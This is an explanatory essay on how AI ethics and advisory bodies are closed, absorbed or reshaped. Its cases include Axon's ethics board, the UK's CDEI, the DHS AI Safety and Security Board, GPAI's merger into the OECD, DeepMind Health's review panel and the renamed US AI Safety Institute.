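Axon had halted its plan for the Taser drone by 6 June, the day the nine members announced their resignations. One commentary, *Ethics Team Scuttles Taser Drone*, credited the board. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, credited both the board and public pressure, and described the plan as thwarted "for now". EFF (2022) disclosed that one of its lawyers was among the nine. Axon's announcement of the drone plan had already drawn criticism from outside the company, so nobody can say how much the resignations added. They probably made it harder for Axon to dismiss its critics as uninformed.

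A resignation seems more likely to work when many members leave together over one decision that the company can easily reverse. Axon lost three-quarters of its board over a product it hadn't yet built. It also sells mainly to police forces, which have to answer to elected officials and the public. At Twitter, three members of a very large council resigned in protest at the company's general direction, and its new owner was willing to attack them in public. Two cases can't establish a rule, but these differences can help a board judge when a threat to resign is likely to work.

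Axon's change of course was also limited. By September 2023 it had bought a maker of military drones, The Markup reported. The purchase shows that Axon was still interested in drones, though not that it had revived its plan for schools. Axon replaced the ethics board with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, whose advice it can also reject.

When the nine members left in protest, they lost what they called an "unparalleled view" of the products that police technology companies were considering. They valued this view partly because they had used it to inform the public and legislators. Without it, they were less likely to hear about Axon's next plan before it became public.

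## Why can a government close its advisory body without announcing it?

A government advisory body that isn't established by statute is little more than a set of appointments. Each appointment has an end date, so if ministers make no new ones, the body runs out of members without anyone having to abolish it. Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) lost its advisory board this way on 9 September 2023, and the government's only public notice at the time was a change to a web page.

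### The promise of a statute

In 2017, the UK government announced plans for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a body that would find gaps in the rules on data and AI, identify good practice and advise ministers. In the June 2018 consultation document, also titled *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, ministers promised to seek a statutory footing for the Centre "as soon as possible" and called this critical to its independence and authority.

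More than 100 organisations and individuals responded to the government's consultation. Most who discussed a statute supported one, but they broadly agreed that the Centre should try out its role first. The government's reply, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, 2018), accepted this and called the Centre's first phase "pre-statutory". Waiting made sense because nobody yet knew which powers the Centre would need. One suggestion was a power to request information.

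In the meantime the Centre was a committee of the department, staffed by the department's civil servants. Its chair had to agree each year's work with the secretary of state. The department promised to answer the Centre's main recommendations within six months and to put its annual report before Parliament, but neither promise was legally binding.

Margot James, the digital minister, told MPs on 20 November 2018 that the Centre would get its statute "as soon as parliamentary time is available". That condition was weak, since British governments largely decide which bills the Commons debates. The Labour MP Liam Byrne objected that the new body had no statutory basis for its independence, according to the transcript in the House of Commons' *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018).

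Almost three years later, on 10 September 2021, the government dropped the plan. John Whittingdale, the minister for media and data, explained why in a written statement (UK Parliament, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, 2021). After an internal review, he had decided that the Centre would mainly help departments and companies put government policy on data and AI into practice, and he considered its status as an expert committee "adequate" for that job. The Centre would also stop reporting to Parliament separately from its department.

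This reasoning is consistent, because a body that carries out a minister's policy needs less independence than one that criticises it. But the minister had chosen the body's new job himself. The separate annual report would also have been a useful warning, since MPs who expect one every year may notice when it doesn't arrive.

### How the board closed

The 2021 statement also announced a refreshed advisory board, which the government had recruited through an open campaign. Edwina Dunn, the deputy chair, led it during the search for a permanent chair. She and 11 other members attended the first meeting that October, according to the minutes from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2021).

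By the summer of 2023, the board was down to eight members. It still had only an interim chair, by then Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge. Someone following the minutes could have taken both facts as signs that the board's future was uncertain.

Members learned around August that the board would end. Whittingdale came to their last meeting, on 5 September, to thank them. The minutes from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2023) record members telling him they were worried about support for the Centre's work while the department had competing priorities on AI. The government was preparing an international summit on AI safety, and some of the Centre's staff were helping with it.

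The board closed four days later. The Record broke the story in *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*, reporting that the department had changed the board's web page in a way that sent no email to subscribers. On 26 September the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation thanked the board in a blog post, *Championing responsible innovation* (2023). One member, Marion Oswald, referred to the board's "disbanding" in her contribution to the post.

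On 17 October, in reply to a parliamentary question about the board's status, the minister Viscount Camrose said that members had served fixed terms, which had ended in September. His answer is in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2023) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records.

"Sacks" is probably too strong a word. The board closed one day short of two years after Whittingdale announced it, which fits the department's account of fixed terms, and the members had some warning and a farewell meeting. The closure wasn't secret, but people outside the government had no easy way to learn of it until a journalist did.

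### Why no announcement was necessary

A minister who wants to close a statutory body normally has to ask legislators to change the law, and they can demand reasons before they vote. The CDEI's board, by contrast, would end when its members' terms ran out unless the department recruited again, as it had in 2021. Recruitment takes a campaign, ministers' approval and someone who thinks the board is worth the effort. Letting the terms run out takes none of these, and the department did not have to give Parliament a vote, debate or report.

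A body that depends on renewal can therefore end because no minister cares enough to save it, even if none wants it gone. This risk grows as ministers change. A former senior official at the Centre told The Record that the government had lost interest in its work. By then the Centre had worked under four prime ministers and seven secretaries of state, and the ministers who had promised it a statute had left their posts.

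Treaty organisations seldom end by expiry, as Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found. In Britain, expiring appointments ended two AI advisory bodies in a single summer.

The other was the AI Council, a committee of independent experts that had advised the government since 2019. The Council heard about its replacement at its last meeting, on 21 June 2023, with the secretary of state present. Its minutes describe a plan to consult individual experts "on an ad hoc basis" (AI Council, 2023). On 7 July, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a notice, *AI Council* (2023), stating that members' terms were coming to an end.

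So the same department ended two boards in the same way about two months apart, but published a notice for only one. Each time, it was free to choose whether to publish one. The table shows how much the publicity varied over the CDEI's life.

| Date | What changed | How the government made it public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 November 2018 | The Centre got its first board and the promise of a statute | A minister's statement in the Commons, followed by questions |
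| 10 September 2021 | The government dropped the plan for a statute | A written statement to both Houses of Parliament |
| 9 September 2023 | The refreshed board closed | A changed web page |
| 6 February 2024 | The Centre got a new name | A news story on the government's website |
| 7 March 2024 | A minister ruled out a new board | An answer to a written question |
| 22 January 2025 | The department split up what was left | The last post on the unit's own blog |

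### Did the government want a wider pool of experts?

Fixed terms explain why the members left, but not why nobody replaced them. AI Council members could serve up to three years, yet the Council lasted four, so the government must have renewed or replaced some appointments. A former CDEI board member told Computer Weekly that there was "certainly an option for the board to continue" (*UK government quietly disbands data ethics advisory board*, 2023).

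In its fuller explanation, the department said that AI was changing quickly and that it wanted to draw on a broader group of experts, including former board members. This has some merit, because a fixed board of eight can't cover every subject, and officials working on recruitment software, for example, may learn more from one specialist than from a quarterly board meeting.

Critics thought the government had lost interest in how public bodies were already using AI, for example to predict welfare fraud. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak was more concerned with the dangers of more powerful future systems. The former board member suggested to Computer Weekly that this focus was also convenient, because ministers could avoid examining their own departments' use of AI.

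In early September 2023, just before the CDEI's board closed, the government appointed an outside advisory board for its Frontier AI Taskforce, the £100 million forerunner of the AI Safety Institute. This is the best evidence against the department's explanation, because it shows that ministers still saw a use for formal boards, at least on the subject that interested them most. It supports the critics' claim about priorities, but it is weaker evidence that ministers wanted to escape scrutiny, since the Centre's staff kept working on algorithmic transparency and fairness.

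A pool also works differently from a board, even if it contains the same people. The CDEI's board members came through the standard public appointments process, met regularly and published minutes. With a pool, officials can choose whom to consult, and the members may never meet to compare what they have heard. Twitter's plan to replace its council with small meetings had the same drawback.

The government invited every AI Council member to join the wider group, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023). But Wendy Hall, a former Council member, told a House of Lords committee that she now had no official role and learned what the government was doing only from the press. The UK Parliament transcript shows that she couldn't tell the committee whether Britain still had a working AI strategy. Hall is only one of the former members, but she had been the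 government's AI Skills Champion, and she would probably have been better informed if the government had used the group regularly.

### What remains of the Centre in 2026

The Centre's staff stayed on without the board. In February 2024 the Centre was renamed the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, which officials thought described its mission more accurately, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2024). The new name left out "Ethics", although ministers maintained that the remit was the same. A month later Julia Lopez, a minister who had welcomed the refreshed board at its first meeting in 2021, ruled out a new advisory board. She said the unit was a directorate of the department and already worked with outside experts, according to Parallel Parliament's *Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2024).

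At the end of March 2024 the unit had the equivalent of about 33 full-time staff. The department broke it up in January 2025, under a new government. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) lists where the work went:

- The Government Digital Service, which builds and runs online public services, took over the work on responsible AI in the public sector.
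- The AI Opportunities Unit took over the work on AI assurance, meaning ways to test and demonstrate that AI systems are trustworthy.
- The Digital Inclusion team took over research on public attitudes.

It soon became hard to trace what had survived. Parallel Parliament's *Innovation* (2025) records that the minister Ian Murray confirmed this list on 20 October 2025. The next day he answered a question about how many people in the Government Digital Service were doing equivalent work. He gave no number and said there was "no direct equivalence" between the old unit's functions and the Service's, according to Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025).

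The Centre's best-known product, a 2021 standard for recording how public bodies use algorithms, has done better than the Centre. The former board member complained in 2023 that central government had barely adopted it, but departments now have to share information about their use of algorithms, as *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (Tennison, 2026) explains.

The nearest thing to a successor board is the Responsible AI Advisory Panel, chaired by Jeni Tennison. The government promised the panel when it split up the unit, opened recruitment six months later and held the first meeting on 2 March 2026, almost two and a half years after the old board closed. The Government Digital Service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* lists the chair and 14 other members, including Neil Lawrence. The panel's creation suggests that officials saw a need for a standing group after all, though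 the ministers who had preferred a pool were no longer responsible.

Tennison calls the panel a pilot and "not a governance body", and warns that it can't assure the public that departments are using AI responsibly. The panel will write a final independent report when its initial term ends. It too could then end if nobody renews it, but this time the public has been able to read about the arrangement from the start.

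### The US Homeland Security board

The US Department of Homeland Security set up its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board on 26 April 2024 to advise on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power and water supplies. According to Akin's *DHS Establishes the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024), the board was also meant to recommend ways to prevent AI from disrupting essential services. Many of its 22 members led large technology companies, and ITPro's *Concerns raised over lack of open source representation on Homeland Security AI* reported critics' complaints that no one on the board represented open-source developers.

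The board lost all its members less than nine months later. On 20 January 2025, the day of President Trump's second inauguration, Acting Secretary Benjamine Huffman ended every membership of the department's advisory committees with immediate effect. He wrote in his memo that he was doing so to stop the misuse of resources and put national security first, and that the outgoing members were welcome to reapply.

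The AI board had no members for seven weeks. Then, on 12 March, the department announced that it would terminate the board and several other "discretionary" committees, which no law required it to have. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members* (2025) links this to an order from Trump to find and close unnecessary committees.

Huffman didn't wait for members' terms to end, so the American closure was more abrupt than the British one. It was also easier to follow, because the department recorded its decisions in a memo and a public notice. Neither closure needed a vote. The memo covered every advisory committee in the department, so it is poor evidence that the new administration objected to the AI board's work.

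The memo also applied to a school safety advisory board that Congress had required in a 2022 act. The board's members included parents of children killed in school shootings, and it had met once. Blad (2025) reported in *Trump Admin. Axes Newly Created School Safety Board* that the department wouldn't say whether it planned to appoint new members. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, accused the administration of breaking the law and demanded that it reinstate the board (Blad, *Schumer Tells Trump to Immediately Reinstate School Safety Board*, 2025).

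The school safety board's members lost their seats despite the statute, but Schumer could use it to make a legal argument for reinstating them. Supporters of the AI board could argue only that closing it was unwise.

### New York City's task force

A law created New York City's Automated Decision Systems Task Force, but the task force still struggled to do its job. City agencies were using algorithms in areas such as policing and school admissions. In August 2017 James Vacca, a member of the city council, introduced a bill that would have made agencies publish the algorithms' source code. City officials objected that this might be unworkable and could help people cheat the systems.

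A later draft would have required only a public list of the systems and their purposes. By December the council had removed all the disclosure requirements and kept only a task force to study the subject. The bill passed 47 to 0. *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019) describes these changes in a critical account from the AI Now Institute, a research group with a member on the task force.

The law gave the task force 18 months to recommend, among other things, how people could get an explanation of an automated decision and how the city could detect discrimination. But it gave members no right to see any of the automated systems. It also protected several kinds of information from disclosure, including trade secrets and anything that might interfere with police work.

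The mayor appointed the members in May 2018. At a council hearing in April 2019, the chairs admitted that the task force hadn't examined any city systems or agreed on what counted as one. The city didn't intend to give members a list of systems. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project accused the mayor's office of refusing members' requests for information, in testimony that BetaNYC, a civic technology group, keeps on its website.

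The city did have difficulty with definitions, because the law covered any computerised algorithm that helped an agency make a decision. That could include a spreadsheet, as the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) points out in its final report. Some members also worried about privacy and security. But the city could still have given members a partial list of the most important systems. A week after the hearing, the AI Now Institute published its own list, using news stories and public documents.

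The task force eventually reviewed four examples, from the city's police, fire, education and transport departments. It published its report in November 2019, and the law required it to dissolve 60 days after submitting the report. A city spokesperson told MuckRock that the report reflected "overwhelming consensus" on its main recommendations, according to *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps*. Meredith Whittaker, the member from AI Now, told WNYC that the city could have produced the same report without a task force.

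Both may be right, because members can agree on general recommendations without knowing much about particular systems. The report proposed a new structure for managing the city's algorithms, but members couldn't agree on whether it should have enforcement powers. The mayor created the post of algorithms officer the day the report came out. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *Automated Decision System Task Force* (2019) warned that the officer had no budget yet and no guarantee of getting a full list of systems.

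The law gave the task force a protection that the CDEI's board lacked: it set a deadline for the report and required the mayor to publish it, so the task force couldn't quietly disappear. But a full statutory footing includes powers as well as existence and duties, and the council had left out the most important power. A week after the report appeared, Peter Koo, a former chair of the council's technology committee, introduced a bill to make the city report every year on the automated systems its agencies used.

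## What is kept and what is lost when a larger organisation absorbs a body?

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) is the best documented case of absorption. Its member governments merged it into the OECD in July 2024 after months of negotiation, and the combined body still uses the GPAI name.

### The plan for a climate panel on AI

In June 2018 Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, and France's president, Emmanuel Macron, said they wanted to create an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. They modelled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research for governments. Trudeau and ministers from both governments announced the panel's mandate at a G7 conference that December, according to Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019). Under the mandate published on the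 Prime Minister of Canada's website, the panel would write reports and assessments to guide AI policy. A draft design, Government of Canada's *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), added an independent secretariat and an expectation that participating countries would "consider and advance" the panel's conclusions.

The United States was the only G7 member that refused to join. Lynne Parker, its deputy chief technology officer, told WIRED that the group could be "too heavy-handed". She also thought it would repeat the work of the OECD, which already had a network of AI experts and a set of principles that more than 40 countries had endorsed. Cédric O, France's digital minister, argued that countries needed common rules to keep AI from becoming a tool for controlling populations.

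By January 2020, months before the US joined, the plan's backers had renamed it the Global Partnership on AI. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) explains that the Trump administration wanted no association with the climate panel, and treats the new name as a result of the US joining. Given the timing, it looks more like a concession to win American support.

The US dropped its opposition to GPAI on 28 May 2020. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, said democracies needed shared principles to counter China's use of AI, according to the Associated Press's *US Joins International AI Panel*. In GPAI's *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), 14 countries and the European Union set up working groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation. Centres in Montreal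 and Paris would support the groups' experts, and a third followed in Tokyo. The statement no longer committed governments to advance the experts' conclusions.

The OECD would host the secretariat. The US had cited the OECD's work as a reason not to create a new body, and it supported this arrangement once it joined.

### Why the partnership struggled

Brookings blames GPAI's difficulties on control by its two founders, unstable funding and a disagreement over whether its experts could recommend policy. It is very favourable to the OECD, crediting it with producing practical tools while GPAI stalled. GPAI's own documents support much but not all of Brookings' analysis.

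Canada and France had wanted to lead an independent institution, according to Brookings. Their centres organised the working groups, so other members felt that the partnership wasn't really theirs. GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022) gave the founders less formal control than this suggests. A council of all members approved the themes and projects, and the centres provided only "operational and administrative assistance". But a centre that plans the meetings and pays for the support staff can influence the work without a vote.

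By 2022, at least, the OECD had clear ways to contribute to GPAI, although Brookings also writes that it had none. OECD staff could attend every GPAI meeting and comment on the substance, and every working group had to invite the OECD to take part.

The funding problem is easier to measure. To attract members, GPAI's founders had let them expect small or voluntary contributions, and staff came and went as the money did. The 2022 rules asked members to share the secretariat's costs equally, still through voluntary payments. The merger proposal from GPAI (2024) puts each member's contribution at €54,000. If all 29 members had paid, the secretariat would have received:

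29 × €54,000 ≈ €1.57 million a year, or about $1.7 million

Brookings estimates that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years, but doesn't explain how it got those figures. The secretariat was only part of GPAI. Canada alone had promised up to C$15 million over five years (about US$2.2 million a year), according to WBC-RTI's *Global artificial intelligence research council launches*, and France and Japan also paid for their own centres. GPAI as a whole may therefore have come fairly close to $5 million a year.

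But GPAI couldn't manage this money as one budget. Governments find it very hard to fund a centre that another government runs, so most members had no easy way to support the working groups. This suggests a founder should worry as much about who can spend the money, and for how long, as about the total.

Brookings considers the disagreement over the experts' role the most fundamental problem. Many experts joined expecting to make policy recommendations, but the US and some large European countries insisted that governments would make policy and that GPAI should supply practical tools. The 2018 mandate supports the experts' view, but the 2022 rules support the governments' view because they directed GPAI to focus on applying principles "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy", although experts could still make "practical recommendations".

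According to Brookings, the confusion frustrated the experts and led to few useful publications. *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) also found that GPAI's members had made little progress towards agreeing on meaningful governance initiatives. That is partly a criticism of GPAI's design, since its rules required it to leave norms to others.

GPAI grew from 15 members to 29, including Argentina, Brazil and Senegal. Treaty organisations with more members tend to last longer, but a GPAI member could withdraw just by sending the secretariat a letter.

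### How the members chose a merger

The OECD hosted the secretariat under an agreement with Canada and France that was due to end in December 2023. Negotiations over a replacement failed, and the members extended the arrangement for six months while a working group, which began with 18 members, looked for a permanent solution.

The working group said GPAI could either keep its structure and move the secretariat out of the OECD, or merge with the OECD's AI programme and keep its name. GPAI's executive council, which represented every member, chose the merger on 7 March 2024. On 26 June it approved the final terms and sent them to ministers. They had until 28 June to comment, and silence counted as approval. The hosting agreement expired on 30 June.

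As with the British advisory boards, an end date forced a decision about what would happen next, but in GPAI's case the members had to make it. The date probably also strengthened the case for merging, because after the negotiations failed, anyone who preferred independence had only a few months to find a new host, hire staff and persuade members to keep paying.

### What the merger changed

| | Before the merger | After the merger |
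| --- | --- | --- |
| Members | 28 countries and the EU | 44 countries and the EU at first; 46 and the EU in 2026 |
| Decisions | A two-thirds vote if any member objected | Consensus |
| Secretariat's funding | Voluntary equal shares, €54,000 each in 2024 | Mainly the OECD's core budget; €20,000 a year from each country outside the OECD |
| Choice of experts | Members nominated them or they put themselves forward; three-year terms | Members nominate them or the secretariat invites them; no time limit |
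| Experts' part in decisions | Half the seats on a steering committee with some powers | Seats for working-group co-chairs on a steering group that takes no decisions |
| Reports under the GPAI name | Experts alone were responsible for their working groups' reports | All members must approve them |

Funding GPAI is simpler and cheaper for its members. OECD countries already contribute to the OECD's core budget, so they pay no separate fee. The eight countries outside the OECD pay only €160,000 a year between them, which means GPAI now depends almost entirely on the OECD for its secretariat.

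The merger brought in 16 OECD countries at once. Countries outside the OECD went from six of the 28 on Digital Watch's list of member countries to six of 44, even though one aim was to attract more developing countries. But each of the six gained a veto, because decisions now require consensus. Under the old rules, it took at least ten of the 29 members to block a decision.

An early example came at the first ministerial council after the merger, in Belgrade in December 2024. Someone suggested mentioning the recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. The chair left it out because not all members agreed, according to the meeting record (GPAI, 2025). It was a small matter, but two-thirds of the members could have settled it under the old rules.

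GPAI's experts lost more formal power than any other group. The old steering committee had six government representatives and six experts, and a contested decision needed eight votes to pass, so the experts could block one by voting together. Governments chose the working groups' projects and could comment on drafts, but the experts were responsible for the findings. Every publication carried a disclaimer that GPAI was separate from the OECD.

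The OECD secretariat now drafts each paper with the experts' help, shows governments an outline and then sends them the full text for approval. A government that dislikes a finding can hold up the paper. The old arrangement also had limits. If an outside partner offered significant support for a project through one of the centres, a single member could stop the collaboration by objecting.

The experts kept a separate way to publish. They can run projects outside the official programme under a related brand, after giving members three weeks to comment. The partnership's budget doesn't pay for these projects. GPAI's proposal does not specify what happens if a member objects to one.

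The OECD appears to have only partly absorbed GPAI. GPAI's budget is now part of the OECD's, but GPAI's members still decide whom to admit. They also had to confirm its official name in the Belgrade Declaration from GPAI (2024), "to remove any ongoing uncertainty".

### What the merged body has done

GPAI is still active. Its plenary, the main meeting of member governments, is held twice a year. Ministers met again in New Delhi on 20 February 2026 and, according to the co-chairs' summary (GPAI, 2026), welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia as members.

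The record for 2025 is less clear. Outsourcing Today's *Minister Bogdan Ivan spoke before over 50 ministers* reports that ministers met under GPAI's name in Paris, apparently early that year. They also planned a council in Bratislava for November, according to the Council of the EU's *AOB for the meeting of the Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council* (2025). Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, lists three events at the AI forum in Bratislava in the week of the planned council, and none is a GPAI council.

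The combined body also publishes reports, including OECD's *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026), which draws on interviews with organisations developing or using AI agents. The partnership runs a voluntary system through which developers report how they manage risks, and *Governing agentic AI* presented early findings from the system's second version in late 2026. The New Delhi summary also lists a database of national AI policies, live data on computing capacity and a toolkit for governments writing an AI policy.

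It's hard to tell how much of this work came from GPAI. The paper on agents appears in an OECD series and lists the OECD as its author, with GPAI as one of its keywords. The OECD was already tracking AI incidents and collecting tools for trustworthy AI before the merger, so it might have produced much of the later work anyway.

The Montreal, Paris and Tokyo centres are easier to follow because they still have their own national funding. *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community* lists nine projects under the related brand in 2026. One gives AI teams mentors to help them apply responsible practices, and another helps public bodies share data safely. The centres launched two new projects that year. Canada and France, whose control Brookings criticised, therefore still pay for two of the most independent parts of GPAI.

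The experts' own views on the merger are hard to find. *About our work, partnerships and governance* puts the number of experts at over 500, while the centres' page puts it at more than 240. Emerj's *GPAI and OECD AI groups merge* describes an expert meeting around the first plenary that covered technical risks and long-term effects on society, but its author had advised the OECD since 2018. GPAI's former experts seem to have published no comparable account, perhaps because they are satisfied or have moved on.

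### DeepMind Health's reviewers

In February 2016 the British AI company DeepMind, which Google had bought two years earlier, launched a health unit. Its main product was Streams, an app that alerted hospital staff to abnormal test results. DeepMind also appointed and paid for a panel of nine outsiders to examine the unit's work with Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The panel included Richard Horton, the editor of the medical journal The Lancet (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2017).

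The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel met every quarter and published a report every year. Its 2018 report linked to DeepMind's agreements with four NHS organisations, so readers could check the terms themselves.

The reviewers were willing to criticise the company. In June 2018 they asked it to be "more transparent about its business model" (Digital Health, *Deepmind Health should be ‘more transparent about business model’*, 2018). They also feared that Google's parent company could eventually "drive monopolistic profits" from the data DeepMind could see, according to MacSurfer. King (2018) replied for DeepMind in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* that such challenges "make us better".

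Five months later, *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) announced that the Streams team would join Google. DeepMind then confirmed that it would end the panel, at least in its existing form. DeepMind explained that the panel had been a governance structure for a British unit, whereas Streams would now be part of a global effort (quoted in BIIA, *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data*).

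The explanation is partly reasonable, since a panel that knows the NHS well may be the wrong one to review a product in other countries. But the four agreements in the 2018 report were all with British organisations, and Google could have kept the reviewers for those while setting up something else for the rest of the world.

Nothing shows that Google closed the panel because of the June report, though the timing looks bad. Google was reorganising the whole health unit, not just its oversight. Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* (April 2019) adds that members had questioned how much information they could see, how much weight their recommendations carried and whether DeepMind could stay independent of Google. The panel may therefore have been in trouble before the move.

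The transfer did not release the company from its legal duties. Britain's data protection regulator expected the measures from its audits of the company's handling of patient data to stay in place, according to Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*. The regulator's powers come from statute, so they didn't depend on which part of Google ran the app, whereas the review panel existed only because DeepMind Health wanted it.

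### Does absorption rescue a body or end its independence?

Supporters of GPAI's merger can point out that independence is of little use to a body that can't pay its staff or agree on its job. The OECD offered a steady budget, an existing secretariat and a direct channel to the officials who write AI policy. Governments may also be more likely to use a report they have approved. Roberts and colleagues argue more generally for strengthening existing institutions, because rivalry between states makes an ambitious new one unlikely to work.

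Critics can reply that an expert body should be able to tell governments things they don't want to hear. Under a consensus rule, a report that criticised one member's AI policy would need that member's consent, so drafters may leave the criticism out before anyone objects. The merger would also be difficult to reverse, since the members would again have to find a secretariat and the money for it.

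The climate panel shows that government approval needn't ruin a scientific body. Governments approve the summaries of its reports line by line, but scientists write the long underlying chapters, and anyone can compare the two. The merged GPAI's reports aren't divided this way. Its experts can publish separately under the related brand, but those projects are mostly practical tools and pilots, which are less likely to contain an unwelcome finding.

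The merger is not to blame for every difference between GPAI and the 2018 plan. GPAI had also lost much of its founders' original purpose before it joined the OECD, a change that began with the 2020 launch and was explicit in the 2022 rules. The job of assessing AI for governments has since gone to a UN scientific panel, whose first report informed a meeting of all UN members in the summer of 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

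The merger probably saved GPAI's membership and some of its work but ended its experts' formal independence. Google kept DeepMind's app and the team that made it, but not the review panel, and nothing replaced the panel's published reports. The two cases differ mainly in what each body was for, since an organisation has more reason to continue a body that produces tools and guidance than one that criticises it. The AI Safety Fund falls between the two because it pays for research on models made by the companies that now control it.

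Researchers could test these judgements for GPAI by comparing the working groups' reports from the three years before the merger with the papers that members approved in the three years after it. Readers would see the texts without dates or logos and record whether each one recommends something to governments and whether it criticises a particular country or company. If the later papers were milder, the merger might be the reason, but so might a change in topic or politics.

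Projects under the related brand don't need the members' approval, so comparing them with the approved papers would help to tell these explanations apart. If only the approved papers are milder than the old reports, the approval process is the likely cause. If both are milder, something else is probably responsible. The experts' drafts would be even better evidence, since they would show what governments removed.

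To test whether the merger rescued GPAI's work, researchers would have to compare the merged body's output with what both organisations produced before. Suppose GPAI had published 10 useful reports a year and the OECD 15. If the merged body published 18, that would be more than either had published alone, but seven fewer than their combined 25. Researchers should also count how many of the reports governments used. If governments used 12 of the 18 but only eight of the earlier 25, the merger would still have been worthwhile.

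## How does a body's mission change while the body survives?

A body can keep its staff, its office and its own governance while its work changes. Outsiders find this harder to judge than a merger or a closure, because some change is healthy. An institute that tests AI models would be of little use if it still ran only the tests it designed in 2023. A change in methods or priorities is adaptation if the body still works towards its founding purpose, and mission drift if it moves the body away from that purpose.

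The American and British governments both founded AI safety institutes in 2023 and have since renamed them, the American one twice. The international summits that began the same year have moved from "safety" to "action" and then to "impact".

### A test for mission drift

To test whether a body's mission has changed, a researcher first writes one sentence, based on documents from the founding period, stating the problem the founders wanted the body to work on. The researcher then compares five things before and after the suspected change.

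| What to compare | What would suggest drift | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mandate text | Founding tasks disappear, or new tasks conflict with them | Staff may carry on as before under a new text |
| Budget | Money moves from the founding tasks to others | A steady total can hide such a move |
| Leadership | The host removes leaders for reasons unrelated to their work | People also leave for ordinary reasons |
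| Publications | Work on the founding problem stops appearing | The body may still do the work in private |
| Reporting line | The body answers to someone with a stake in its findings | Decision-makers may also pay more attention to it |

The last step is to ask whether the body still works on its founding problem and has enough money and access to make progress. If so, the other changes are probably adaptation. If the answer has been no for about a year, the body has drifted. The table leaves out the body's name because a host can change it without changing anything else.

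The test works only while the founding problem exists. The Bank for International Settlements, for example, turned to central banking after its work on German reparations had ended, so the change was not drift. The test is also less decisive when a body began with several purposes, because it may drop one and keep the rest.

### The American institute's first new name

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, on President Biden's instructions, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The institute's original mission was to work out how to measure and reduce the risks of advanced AI. The department wanted it to develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and to give researchers places to run tests.

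In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" for too long (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). NIST (2025) described the new centre as industry's main point of contact within the government for testing and joint research.

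MacKenzie, on behalf of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the institute's renaming in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* as a continuation of its "core mission under a new name". But Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, calls the renaming "more than cosmetic" because it moved the emphasis from safety to standards and innovation.

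The mandate gives each of them some support. It requires the centre to test models for "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, which were among the original institute's main concerns, but omits authentication of AI-generated content. It also requires the centre to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This last task is the strongest evidence of drift in the text, because a body that represents companies' interests abroad has a reason to be lenient with them at home. But the testing remained, so the 2025 change mostly narrowed the mission.

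### What happened to the centre in 2026

The second new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, was part of a wider change of vocabulary. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order that adopted "super intelligence" in place of AI. NIST renamed its general topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), the day after the order, and NASA is updating its communications to match, according to a note on Friesen's *What is Super Intelligence?* (2024). The mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is close to the 2025 text that SSTI, an innovation policy group, summarised, with "SI" in place of "AI". The new name is therefore poor evidence of drift, and the other comparisons are more informative.

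| | The institute in 2024 | The centre in autumn 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mandate | Measure and reduce the risks of advanced AI | Serve as industry's contact point; test for security risks; resist foreign regulation |
| Budget | Up to $10 million from Congress | $10 million from Congress, plus a loan |
| Leadership | One director from February | Two directors gone since April; an acting director |
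| Publications | Guidance; joint tests of American models before release | Guidance; tests of Chinese models |
| Reporting line | Through NIST to the commerce secretary | Formally the same, but staff asked to report informally to a White House office |

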